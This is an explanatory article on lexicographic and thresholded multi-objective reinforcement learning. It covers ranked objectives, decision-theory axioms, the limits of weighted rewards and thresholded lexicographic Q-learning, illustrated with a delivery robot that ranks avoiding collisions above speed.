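# Lexicographic and Prioritized Objectives in Reinforcement Learning

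## Decision processes with several ranked objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it looks for the behaviour that brings the most reward overall. Most methods assume a single reward, but many real tasks have several aims. Sometimes one aim matters so much more than another that no gain on the lesser aim should justify a loss on the greater. For example, the owner of a delivery robot wants it to be quick, but above all wants it not to hit anyone.

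Lexicographic reinforcement learning deals with agents that rank their objectives by importance. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only for words that share the first. In the same way, the agent compares two courses of action by its most important objective and uses the next objective only to break a tie.

### One agent and one reward

The standard model of a learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a robot might carry parcels from a loading bay to an office. At each time step, say one minute, the robot is in some state, which includes its position, its battery level, and whether somebody is walking nearby. It takes an action, such as entering the corridor or slowing down, then receives a reward and moves to a new state. The new state can depend on chance, since a person might step out of a doorway, so the model gives each possible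 next state a probability. A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each action.

Suppose the reward is −1 for every minute until delivery. The return is the total reward from now on, and the agent tries to maximize the expected return, which here means arriving soon. Many tasks also have a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. Without discounting, a four-minute trip has a return of −4 and a twelve-minute trip has a return of −12. With γ = 0.9, the returns are about −3.4 and −7.2. Discounting keeps the total finite in tasks that never end. For tasks that do end, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, also allows γ = 1, and the robot's numbers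 below use that setting.

The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent with the Q-values of the best policy doesn't need a map of the building, because it can take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Q-values of neighbouring states hang together. If the corridor entrance is three minutes from the office, then stepping into the corridor from one minute further back is worth −1 − 3 = −4. The general form of this, for the best policy, is the Bellman optimality equation:

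Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and E averages over chance. The equation covers one step, and the Q-value of the next state accounts for everything after it. This works because of the Markov property, which Sutton and Barto treat as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The best way from the corridor entrance to the office is then the same wherever the robot came from and however long it took. If some part of the history does matter, such as how far earlier detours have drained the battery, the state must include it.

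Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, turns the equation into a learning rule. The agent keeps a table of estimates, one for each state and action, and after every step it moves the relevant entry part of the way towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves an estimate. In the last two minutes of the corridor, with all estimates starting at 0 and α = ½, the first trip lowers the estimates for both positions to −0.5. On the second trip, the estimate for the farther position falls to −1.0, because its target now includes the nearer position's −0.5, and the estimate for the nearer position falls to −0.75. On the third trip, the farther one falls to −1.375. The estimates approach the true values, −2 and −1, although the robot never adds up a whole trip. The rule works because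 the best continuation from a state does not depend on how the agent got there, so one stored number can summarize the rest of the trip.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning's table of values converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink, but not too quickly. The proof extends to undiscounted tasks in which the agent is certain to reach an end state. It assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations. This matters for large problems, where a neural network usually replaces the table.

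### Several rewards at once

The robot now also receives a safety reward R₁, which is −1 in any minute in which it hits someone and 0 otherwise. The speed reward R₂ is still −1 per minute. The reward is now a vector, which makes the model a multi-objective MDP, and every policy π has two expected returns, J₁(π) and J₂(π). J₁ is the negative of the collision probability if a trip has at most one collision, and J₂ is the negative of the expected travel time. Three policies might score as follows.

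| Policy | Collision probability | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast through the corridor | 2% | 4 minutes |
| Slow through the corridor | 0.5% | 6 minutes |
| Round by the service hallway | 0.1% | 12 minutes |

Any two policies are comparable under a single reward, but they may not be under two. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All three policies in the table are Pareto-optimal. A fourth, which takes the hallway and stops at the lift on the way (0.1%, 15 minutes), would not be, because the plain hallway route is equally safe and quicker. The Pareto criterion eliminates bad policies, but the designer has to add a preference to choose among the others.

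### Weights, limits and ranks

The most common preference is a weighted sum. The designer decides how many minutes a collision counts as and adds this to the travel time. At 100 minutes per collision, the fast corridor scores −6, the slow corridor −6.5 and the hallway −12.1, so the fast corridor is chosen. The method is practical because a weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward, and ordinary Q-learning therefore applies without change, provided that all the objectives have the same discount factor. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, accept the method where objectives share a unit such as money, but object that objectives usually do not share one.

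Choosing the weights is the hard part. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) describes the usual workflow as semi-blind. An engineer guesses the weights, trains the agent, looks at its behaviour and guesses again. A small change to a weight may have no effect or a large one. In the table, the slow corridor stays the best route as the collision penalty rises from 200 to 1,400 minutes, but past 1,500 the robot switches to the hallway. The engineer also ends up making decisions that belong to others, such as how much flood risk a government should accept for more hydroelectric power. A single number also explains little afterwards. In the guide's example, a robot has smashed a vase, and its one value function shows only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. Separate objectives would show that swerving removed nearly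 all risk to the vase but added 0.5% to the chance of hitting the dog, a trade-off that an owner can agree or disagree with.

A policy can be Pareto-optimal among a fixed set of policies without being best under any weights. Suppose the slow corridor had a collision probability of 1% and took 9 minutes. It would still be Pareto-optimal among the three routes, yet the fast corridor scores higher if a collision is weighted at less than 500 minutes, and the hallway scores higher if it is weighted at more than about 333. This is consistent with the well-known theorem that every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some choice of weights, because the theorem applies when the robot may pick its route at random. Taking the fast corridor on 47% of trips and the hallway on the rest gives a collision probability just under 1% and an average time of 8.2 minutes. This beats the slow corridor on both counts,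 so the slow corridor is no longer Pareto-optimal.

A constrained MDP replaces the penalty with a limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the problem as maximising expected return over all policies whose expected cumulative cost is at most κ. With collisions as the cost and κ = 1%, the limit rules out the fast corridor. The agent then takes the slow corridor because it is quicker than the hallway, and reducing collisions further below the limit does not improve the objective.

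The designer therefore has to know roughly what is achievable. At κ = 0.05% no policy in the table qualifies, so the problem has no solution. The same happens when several limits conflict, say 0.2% on collisions and a ten-minute deadline, and a constrained MDP has no ranking to decide which limit to relax. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names this as a main weakness of constrained MDPs for tasks with explicit priorities. Tercan and Prabhu point out that a designer can restore the ranking by hand, first solving the problem with only the most important constraint, then adding the next one, and stopping when the constraints can no longer all hold. With K objectives this can mean solving about K constrained problems.

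The strict lexicographic order needs neither a weight nor a limit. It starts with all policies, keeps only those with the highest J₁, then keeps those among them with the highest J₂, and continues down the list. Equivalently, one policy beats another if it is better on the first objective where the two differ. In the table, the hallway wins at the first step, with 0.1%, so travel time is never compared. If the route by the lift had also been an option, both would have passed the first step and the plain hallway would have won on travel time.

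Each of the three policies therefore wins under a different criterion: the fast corridor with a penalty of 100 minutes, the slow corridor under a limit of 1%, and the hallway under the strict order. The first two results depend on the numbers chosen. For example, a penalty above 1,500 minutes also makes the hallway the best choice, though whether a single reward can always reproduce the order is a harder question. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) stress that ranking two rewards is qualitatively different from maximising one under a constraint on the other, and that the two approaches will in general lead to different policies. They add that ranking has a practical advantage, because the designer need not know beforehand how safe the environment allows the agent to be.

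### Origins, and why safety usually comes first

Researchers in dynamic programming, the mathematics of multi-stage decisions, had studied ranked criteria since the 1960s. *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) brought the idea into reinforcement learning. It opens with Leibniz's ass, which stands midway between two plates of food. If the ass walks to one plate, a thief may take the other, and it starves because it is too greedy to risk losing either. A sensible ranking of its two objectives, eating and guarding the food, puts eating first so that it survives. The paper also mentions Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in which protecting humans comes first and each later law holds only where it does not conflict with the earlier ones.

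They also saw that a lower objective matters only if several policies tie for best on the higher one. An ass that ranks food first and always wants more of it will never guard anything. They therefore capped the food count at the amount that keeps the animal alive, so that all policies under which it survives tie on food and the number of stolen plates decides between them. The delivery robot has a worse version of this problem. A policy that leaves it parked in the loading bay has zero collision probability, so the strict order ranks that policy above all three routes in the table, and the parcel never arrives.

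A strict order works better in games, because ties are common. Gábor and colleagues tested it on noughts and crosses, with avoiding defeat as the first objective and finishing quickly as the second. Across every line of play it could meet, the learner with both objectives avoided defeat in 85% to 100% of the final positions, depending on the opponent it had trained against, compared with 73% to 76% for a learner with only the first objective. This gap is little evidence about the effect of priorities themselves, because the second objective happened to make untried moves look attractive, and the single-objective learner did about as well once the researchers added a standard method of exploration.

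Safety is usually the top objective because these systems are physical. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an unsafe action in a car, a power grid or a building can injure people, break equipment or interrupt service, and saving time does not undo such harm. For automated driving, it ranks avoiding collisions first, following traffic regulations second, and fuel economy or comfort last. Qiu and colleagues rank collision avoidance above lane keeping, and lane keeping above speed. This order seems to match how people already talk about driving, since a passenger who would trade a little comfort for speed would not accept a collision in exchange.

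The word "lexicographic" does not always mean the strict order. Yang and colleagues first train a policy to minimise safety cost, then maximise performance over all policies whose safety cost stays under a limit κ. With a limit of 1%, their definition would select the slow corridor instead of the hallway, as a constrained MDP does.

Prioritizing safety in the final policy does not make training safe. Q-learning has to try every action in every state, including the bad ones, and Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms' guarantees cover only the final policy, not safety during learning. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by training only on previously recorded data, so the agent never has to experiment on a real road while learning.

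## What a strict priority order means and when one reward can express it

A collision penalty above 1,500 minutes sends the delivery robot through the service hallway, the same route that the strict order selects. In a building where the designer knows every route and every risk, a strict order is nearly the same as a weighted sum with a very large weight. But such a sum doesn't correctly describe what the designer wants in any building, because a strict order violates the continuity axiom in the theory of choice under risk.

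### Four axioms for choices under risk

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built this theory in the 1940s. They compared lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Every route in the robot's building is a lottery. The fast corridor, for example, offers a 98% chance of a four-minute delivery and a 2% chance of a collision. The theory places four conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries:

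- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options, with the same probability, does not change which one the person prefers.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

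*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates Independence with food. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate, whatever the coin's bias.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a single number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Reinforcement learning relies on a similar idea, Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling and colleagues proved that the hypothesis holds exactly when preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, which fixes how much an extra step at the start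 shrinks the difference between two futures.

Putting safety strictly first conflicts with Continuity. Suppose the best outcome is a four-minute delivery, the middle one is a twelve-minute delivery and the worst is a collision. Continuity requires a break-even risk, a chance of collision at which the quick trip is exactly as good as the slow one. A weighted sum always has one. If a collision counts as 100 extra minutes, the break-even risk is 8%, because the quick trip saves eight minutes. At 10,000 minutes it is 0.08%, and at a million it is 0.0008%, so it keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. A strict safety-first order has no break-even risk, because the quick trip is worse than the slow one at any risk above zero and better at zero risk.

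The strict order satisfies the other three axioms. It can compare any two lists of expected returns, and its preferences never form a cycle. Independence holds because mixing a third lottery into both options shrinks every difference between their expected returns by the same factor. The first objective on which they differ therefore stays the same, and so does the preferred option.

### What remains without Continuity

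In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to preferences that need not satisfy Continuity. He showed that preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence if and only if each outcome has a list of d utilities such that the person always prefers the lottery whose expected utilities are higher in the strict lexicographic order. With d = 1 this is the original theorem. Preferences that satisfy these three axioms can therefore always be represented by either a single utility or a ranked list of utilities.

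The theorem also shows which changes to the utilities preserve the strict order. The designer can multiply any utility by a positive number, add a constant to it, or add a multiple of a higher-priority utility to it. For example, adding a collision penalty to the robot's travel time preserves this order, because travel time matters only between routes with equal collision risk, and those routes have equal penalties.

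A constrained MDP can violate Independence as well as Continuity. Bowling and colleagues construct a small example of the Independence violation, and the robot's routes provide another. Under a 1% limit on collisions, the slow corridor (0.5%, 6 minutes) ranks above the fast one (2%, 4 minutes), which breaks the limit. Now suppose the robot uses the corridor on only 40% of its trips and the hallway on the rest. With the fast corridor, its collision probability is 0.86% and its average time is 8.8 minutes. With the slow corridor, the figures are 0.26% and 9.6 minutes. Both plans meet the limit, so the faster plan ranks higher. Adding the same hallway trips to both options has reversed the preference, which violates Independence.

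### Rewards that arrive over time

Hausner's theorem deals with a single choice, while a learning agent collects reward step by step. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extended it to sequences of events, such as entering a corridor, passing a person and delivering a parcel. They add an axiom called Memorylessness. An event either leaves the preferences between possible futures unchanged or ends the task, so that all futures become equally good. Under this axiom and Hausner's three, the utility of an event e followed by a future h is

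u(e, h) = r(e) + Γ(e) · u(h)

This has the form of the Bellman equation, a reward plus a discounted future, but r and u are lists of d numbers. The d × d matrix Γ(e) replaces the discount factor. Its diagonal entries discount each objective's own future. The entries above the diagonal are zero, so a lower-priority objective never affects a higher-priority one. A stronger axiom about time reduces Γ to an ordinary discount factor γ.

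Hausner's theorem doesn't fix the number of objectives. To arrive at exactly two, Shakerinava and colleagues introduce the Safety First axiom. There is an outcome z so bad that, for any safe lotteries A and B and any probability ε greater than zero,

ε · z + (1 − ε) · A is worse than B.

This is true even if A is the best delivery imaginable, B is the worst, and ε is one in a trillion. Continuity still holds among safe lotteries, so we can rank any lotteries by their probability of safety and break ties by expected utility given safety.

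In their notation, a safe outcome with utility v has the pair (0, v) and the catastrophe has (−1, 0). If v is minus the travel time, the expected pair is (−0.02, −3.92) for the fast corridor and (−0.001, −11.99) for the hallway. The hallway wins on the first entry. Over time, the first entry passes back unchanged from each step to the one before it, and the second follows the rule

u₂(e, h) = (1 + u₁(h)) · r(e) + γ(e) · u₂(h)

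where 1 + u₁(h) is the probability that the rest of the trip is safe. For a robot one minute before the fast corridor, without discounting, this gives 0.98 × (−1) − 3.92 = −4.9, which is 98% of a five-minute trip. A reward therefore counts only in futures that stay safe.

Under this model, all catastrophes are equally bad. A collision on the first delivery has the same utility as a collision after a thousand successful ones, and hitting one person is as bad as hitting three. The model also gives the robot no reason to stop and call for help after a collision, because every future then has the same utility. A designer who cares about any of this needs a more detailed top objective.

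### Optimal policies under a strict order

In an ordinary discounted MDP, some stationary deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, is optimal from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the same is true of every finite lexicographic MDP in which all diagonal entries of Γ are below 1. They prove this by solving the MDP for the top objective and removing every action that is not optimal for it. The remaining policies tie on that objective, so the second objective defines an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, and the procedure repeats down the list. The optimal policies are exactly those that choose among the surviving actions in every state.

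Constrained MDPs lack this property. If the robot may choose at random under a 1% limit, it does best by taking the fast corridor on one trip in three and the slow corridor on the others. This meets the limit exactly and takes 5.3 minutes on average, compared with 6 for the slow corridor alone. The best stationary policy can also depend on where the trip starts. Shakerinava and colleagues trace these differences to Independence, which constrained MDPs violate and strict orders satisfy.

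The result has a gap, because its condition on the diagonal rules out the paper's own model of a single unsafe outcome. In that model, the probability of safety passes back from step to step without shrinking, so the first diagonal entry must be exactly 1, as the paper's derivation shows. Discounting it would change the preference. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision 100 steps away would count only 37% as much as a collision now, and the agent could improve its safety score by postponing accidents.

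The conclusion still holds for this model if the second diagonal entry is below 1. Let V be the lowest achievable probability of catastrophe from the current state, and suppose the agent always takes an action that keeps the expected value of V unchanged. V equals 1 once the catastrophe has happened and is never negative, so the probability of catastrophe by any given time cannot exceed the initial V. Because the initial V is the lowest achievable probability, choosing such an action at every step is enough to minimize the risk of catastrophe. The second objective, which has ordinary discounting, can then decide among these actions as before.

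The argument fails if the top objective is to reach a target. Suppose the robot's first priority is to deliver the parcel eventually, with no discount for delay, and its second is to save battery. Waiting one more minute in the loading bay leaves the chance of eventual delivery at 100%, so waiting always survives the first filter. It also uses less battery than driving, so the robot waits forever. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in games of chance against an opponent, where a player can circle between two states by locally optimal moves and never reach the target. The paper introduces an extra type of objective to prevent this. It also proves that deterministic optimal strategies still exist, and that they need memory only to record which objectives the player has already met or lost.

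### When a large weight is enough

Without Continuity, no single utility can reproduce a designer's preferences over all lotteries, but a designer working on one building may not need all lotteries. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied when one reward can rank all the policies in a given environment exactly as several rewards do. They found that this is possible only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards, which rules out a strict lexicographic order except in degenerate cases, such as two rewards that always rank policies identically.

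To see why, suppose a robot collision counts as 100,000 minutes. One policy always takes the hallway and stops at the lift on the way, with a 0.1% collision risk and an average time of 15 minutes. The other takes the plain hallway but uses the fast corridor on one trip in a thousand, with a 0.1019% risk and an average time of 11.99 minutes. The strict order ranks the lift route higher because it is slightly safer. The weighted sum ranks the other policy higher because its total is 113.9 minutes, compared with 115 for the lift route. A larger weight would rank this pair correctly, but a policy that uses the corridor even more rarely would then produce the same error.

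Both methods still agree that the best policy is to take the plain hallway every time. Skalse and Abate concentrate on the full ranking because learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. If only the best policy matters, the question is trivial, because a reward of 0 for the action a stationary deterministic policy takes in each state and −1 for any other action makes that policy optimal. An appendix to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* extends this to any set of policies defined by a list of acceptable actions in each state. The optimal policies of a lexicographic MDP form such a set. But to write such a reward, the designer must already know which actions are optimal in each state.

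A large weight requires less knowledge. Suppose two objectives share a discount factor in an environment with finitely many states and actions, so there are finitely many stationary deterministic policies. Let D be the range of J₂ across these policies, and let g be the smallest nonzero gap in J₁ between any two of them. Each policy's score is then W · J₁ + J₂, for some weight W > D/g.

If one policy is better than another on J₁, it is better by at least g, which adds at least W · g to its score. It can lose at most D on J₂, which is less than W · g, so its score is always higher. If the two policies tie on J₁, their scores differ only by J₂. The weighted sum therefore ranks these policies exactly as the strict order does. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that, for any weights, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal among all policies, and the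 same holds for the strict order, so the search for the best policy can leave out random ones.

With a smallest gap of 0.001 and a range of 100, the condition requires a weight above 100,000. At 100,001, a safety gain of 0.001 adds 100.001 to the score, slightly more than the second objective can subtract. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. For the robot's three routes, the smallest gap is 0.4 percentage points and the range is 8 minutes, so the condition requires a weight above 2,000, although any weight above 1,500 selects the hallway.

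Results on safety penalties are similar. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as a trap that gives a reward of −C forever, and works out how large C must be for every unsafe action to have a lower Q-value than every safe one. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that any large enough penalty yields controllers that are safe and optimal.

Such weights can be hard to use in practice. A task with 50 states and four actions in each has about 10³⁰ stationary deterministic policies. If their collision probabilities all differ, at least two of them are no more than about 10⁻³⁰ apart. Finding the best policy depends only on the gap between it and the runner-up, but the designer usually can't know that gap in advance. Large weights also cause small differences in the second objective to be lost to rounding. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers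 near 100,000 are about 0.008 apart, so smaller differences in travel time disappear.

The weight also does not carry over to a new environment, because D and g depend on the environment's routes and risks. Suppose the robot moves to a larger site where two routes differ in risk by only 0.0001 and the second objective has a range of 1,000. The required weight rises to 10 million. With the old weight of 100,000, the extra risk lowers the total reward by only 10 points, so the robot accepts it for any gain above 10. For any finite weight, some environment will lead the agent to give up some of the first objective for enough of the second. For this reason, Shakerinava and colleagues specify preferences independently of the environment, though they accept that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

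### Compressing the lower objective

Because D can grow without limit, one solution is to compress the lower objective into a fixed range. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it cares more about people than about its own goals. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, explores this idea in a small simulated world where an agent can pursue its own task or bring water to people who ask for it. Balogh proves which ways of combining the two objectives keep care the higher priority.

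A fixed penalty for harm can't enforce a strict priority if the agent's own reward can grow large enough to outweigh it. Suppose serving a person earns 3 points, and ignoring their request counts as harm, with a penalty of 100. The agent then scores higher by ignoring the request whenever its own task earns more than 103 points. Raising the penalty to 1,000 moves this threshold to 1,003. Multiplying the value of a harmful action by a small positive factor also fails once that value is large enough.

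Balogh then considers a single situation with a fixed set of permitted actions. If the agent's own values all lie between −M and M, subtracting a penalty c from forbidden actions works if and only if c > 2M. This is the condition W > D/g again, with range D = 2M and gap g = 1. If the values have no bound, they can be compressed with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1 and preserves order. An action with own value x scores 1 + σ(x) if it is permitted and σ(x) if it is forbidden. A forbidden action worth a million scores just under 1, so it loses to a permitted action worth −5, which scores 1.007. Permitted actions stay ranked by the agent's own values.

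This doesn't contradict the impossibility result. Balogh's actions are either permitted or forbidden, and something else must decide which, whereas a strict order also has to rank different degrees of risk. The scheme also compresses an action's final value, not the reward at each step. Skalse and Abate proved that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, two rewards order all trajectories the same way only if one's return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other's. No reward function therefore produces the compressed return, so the agent has to compress its values when it chooses an action. Rounding limits the scheme too. In 32-bit arithmetic, a permitted action worth −20 and a forbidden one worth 20 both round to exactly 1, and Balogh counts a tie as a failure.

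### Should a tiny gain in safety outweigh everything else?

A strict order can be coherent without being what anyone wants. The argument for it starts with a claim many people would accept, that some outcomes, such as killing a pedestrian, are so bad that no amount of saved time makes up for them. It then extends this claim from outcomes to risks, concluding that no amount of saved time makes up for any chance of a death. This is the Safety First axiom. Together with Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, and with Continuity among safe outcomes, it leads to a strict order with safety on top.

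Suppose that a fleet of delivery robots has a two-in-a-billion chance of killing someone on each trip. A new controller would reduce this to one in a billion, but no parcel would ever arrive. The strict order selects the new controller. For a fleet that makes a million trips a day, this prevents one expected death every 1,000 days and gives up a billion deliveries. Few people would run a service this way, and even people who call human life priceless accept a small risk of death when they drive to the shops.

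Most of them would therefore reject the step from outcomes to risks. But anyone who accepts an extra one-in-a-billion risk of death for one delivery, and whose preferences satisfy Independence, is treating a death as no worse than a billion lost deliveries. They then have a finite exchange rate, which a weighted sum can express. At a million minutes per death, an extra one-in-a-billion risk is equivalent to 0.001 minutes, so the robot should accept a detour of up to 0.06 seconds to avoid it. The disagreement is about whether the designer has no finite exchange rate or only a very high one.

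A defender of the strict order could define the top objective more broadly, which would help in this example but would not remove the difficulty. If the robots stop delivering, people will collect their parcels by car, which is more dangerous. A top objective that included the resulting deaths would favour the working robots. But one can always imagine a case without such side effects.

A better reply is that an agent with a finite exchange rate will take the risk if its estimate of the lower objective is badly wrong or if someone can offer it an enormous reward, as Balogh's agent does at 1,003 points. A strict order rules this out. But a strict order is just as sensitive to errors in the higher objective, since a false difference of one in a billion in estimated risk can make the agent give up all performance. Which error is worse depends on the application.

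Shakerinava and colleagues write that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only when the objectives cannot be traded off against each other, and that such cases may be less common in practice. They suggest the example of an AI system whose first objective is to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits its influence.

Even when the ranking is right, the lower objectives may have no effect, because they only break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate their model with a four-step task in which leaving certain states carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. From one state, going left is safer, so the agent gives up a high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes right and collects more reward. This second choice depends on an exact tie. If the risk on the right were 10.00001%, the agent would go left and lose the extra reward.

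Outside games, exact ties occur where a risk is truly zero, but they are rare when an agent estimates risk from experience. If two routes both have a true collision risk of 0.1% and a robot tries each 10,000 times, it will count the same number of collisions on both only about 9% of the time. The rest of the time, a strict order makes the robot take the route that happened to have fewer collisions, no matter how much longer it takes. Designers therefore usually loosen the order with either thresholds, beyond which extra safety is ignored, or slack, a small loss of safety that the agent may accept for better performance.

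## Thresholds and thresholded lexicographic Q-learning

A threshold τ is the level of an objective above which further improvement doesn't count. If the delivery robot's owner sets τ₁ = −0.01, a collision risk of 1% is good enough, and a route with a risk of 0.1% gets no extra credit. The cap that Gábor and colleagues put on the food of Leibniz's ass was such a threshold.

### The thresholded comparison

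With K objectives, the designer sets K − 1 thresholds, one for each objective except the last. To compare two policies, we replace each return Jᵢ by min(Jᵢ, τᵢ), leave the last return as it is, and apply the strict lexicographic order to the results. Here are the robot's three routes with τ₁ = −0.01:

| Route | (J₁, J₂) | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Fast corridor | (−0.020, −4) | (−0.020, −4) |
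| Slow corridor | (−0.005, −6) | (−0.010, −6) |
| Service hallway | (−0.001, −12) | (−0.010, −12) |

The fast corridor loses on the first objective. The other two routes now tie on it, so the slow corridor wins on travel time. The clip also rules out staying in the loading bay forever. That policy's perfect safety score of 0 becomes −0.010, the same as the two tied routes, and it loses on travel time.

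A constrained MDP with a 1% limit would select the same route. The two methods differ when no policy meets the safety threshold. With τ₁ = −0.0005, all three routes miss the threshold, so clipping leaves their safety scores unchanged. Thresholded Q-learning then selects the hallway because it is the safest of the three, whereas a constrained MDP has no solution among them.

### When the order matters

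Suppose travel time also has a threshold and energy use comes last. With limits of 1% on collisions and ten minutes on time, only the slow corridor meets both, so it is chosen whether safety or time ranks first. With limits of 2.5% and ten minutes, both corridor routes qualify, and energy use decides between them under either ranking. Tercan and Prabhu note that in general, if a single policy can meet all the thresholds, their order is irrelevant and the task is an ordinary constrained MDP.

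The order of the objectives starts to matter when the limits are 0.2% risk and ten minutes, because no route meets both. If safety ranks first, the robot takes the hallway and arrives two minutes late. If the deadline ranks first, the two corridor routes tie because both meet it, and the robot takes the slower one because its 0.5% risk is closer to the limit.

Tercan and Prabhu's method of adding constraints one at a time handles such conflicts. With safety first, the method begins by maximising J₁. The safest route has a risk of 0.1%, which is within the 0.2% limit, so the method next maximises J₂ subject to J₁ ≥ τ₁. The quickest route that satisfies this constraint takes 12 minutes. This misses the deadline, so the robot takes that route and the method never optimises energy.

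The method solves at most K constrained problems for K objectives, and Tercan and Prabhu add that a binary search could need fewer. Any policy that meets the first eight thresholds also meets the first four, so the designer can start testing in the middle of the list. For 15 thresholds, four tests are enough to find how many, starting from the first, a single policy can meet.

### Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning

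Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ) tries to learn the right policy in a single run, without a constrained solver. It keeps one Q-table per objective and updates all of them after every step. In the version that Gábor and colleagues proposed, the tables hold clipped values. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives the rewards r₁ to r_K and arrives in s′, the update for objective i is

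Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Qᵢ(s, a) + α · min( τᵢ, rᵢ + γ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′) )

For the last objective, τ is infinite, so the clip has no effect. The maximum covers only the actions a′ that the higher objectives have left over in s′. These are the admissible actions, and the agent finds them by filtering:

1. Start with all the actions available in the state.
2. Keep those with the highest stored Q₁. Every action that reaches τ₁ has the same stored value, so they all survive together.
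3. Among the survivors, keep those with the highest stored Q₂, and continue to objective K − 1.
4. Take the remaining action with the highest Q_K.

Suppose the robot has reached the door of a busy canteen and has four actions. Its threshold is still τ₁ = −0.01.

| Action | True Q₁ | Stored Q₁ | Q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at full speed | −0.030 | −0.030 | −3 |
| Keep to the wall | −0.008 | −0.010 | −5 |
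| Wait for a gap | −0.004 | −0.010 | −7 |
| Go round outside | 0 | −0.010 | −11 |

The highest stored Q₁ is −0.010, so the filter removes only the full-speed crossing. The robot keeps to the wall, which has the highest Q₂ of the other three actions. Under the strict order, it would have gone outside, and with a threshold of −0.005, it would have waited for a gap. If all four actions missed the threshold, their stored values would be unclipped, and the robot would take the safest one.

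The update for the step that brought the robot to the door uses rewards of 0 and −1, because the step took one minute without a collision. Let the old estimates for that step be −0.014 and −8, with α = ½ and γ = 1. The safety target is −0.010, which moves the first estimate to −0.012. The time target is −1 − 5 = −6, which moves the second to −7.

The time target uses −5, the value of keeping to the wall, because the robot will not cross at full speed. Maximizing over all four actions would instead give a target of −1 − 3 = −4, the travel time of a route the robot has already ruled out. Gábor and colleagues warned that applying ordinary Q-learning to each objective separately makes this mistake.

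### Clipping only when choosing

Clipping can also make an acceptable action look too risky. Suppose an earlier action leads with equal probability to a quiet area, where the remaining collision risk is 0.2%, or to a crowded one, where it is 1.6%. The action's true risk is 0.9%, which is within the 1% limit. But the quiet area's stored value is −0.010, because clipping discards any safety beyond the threshold. The average of −0.010 and −0.016 is −0.013, so the action appears to miss the threshold. In a 2004 revision of their paper, Gábor and colleagues note that the clipped values are only a lower bound on the correct ones. A policy that meets the threshold according to the table therefore does meet it, but the agent may overlook the best policy.

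Neural networks make this worse. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) shows this for a safety reward of −1 per collision. In a safe state, the clipped update is correct only if the network's error in the next state is smaller than (1 − 1/γ) · τ. With τ = −0.01 and γ = 0.99, an underestimate of just over 0.0001 is enough to push a perfectly safe action below the threshold.

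Li and Czarnecki therefore store unclipped values. They still take the maximum over admissible actions only, and they apply the relaxation only when filtering. With a fixed threshold, the filter would keep every action whose Qᵢ is at least τᵢ, or the single best action if none qualifies. The action in the example above would then have a stored value of −0.009 and pass the filter.

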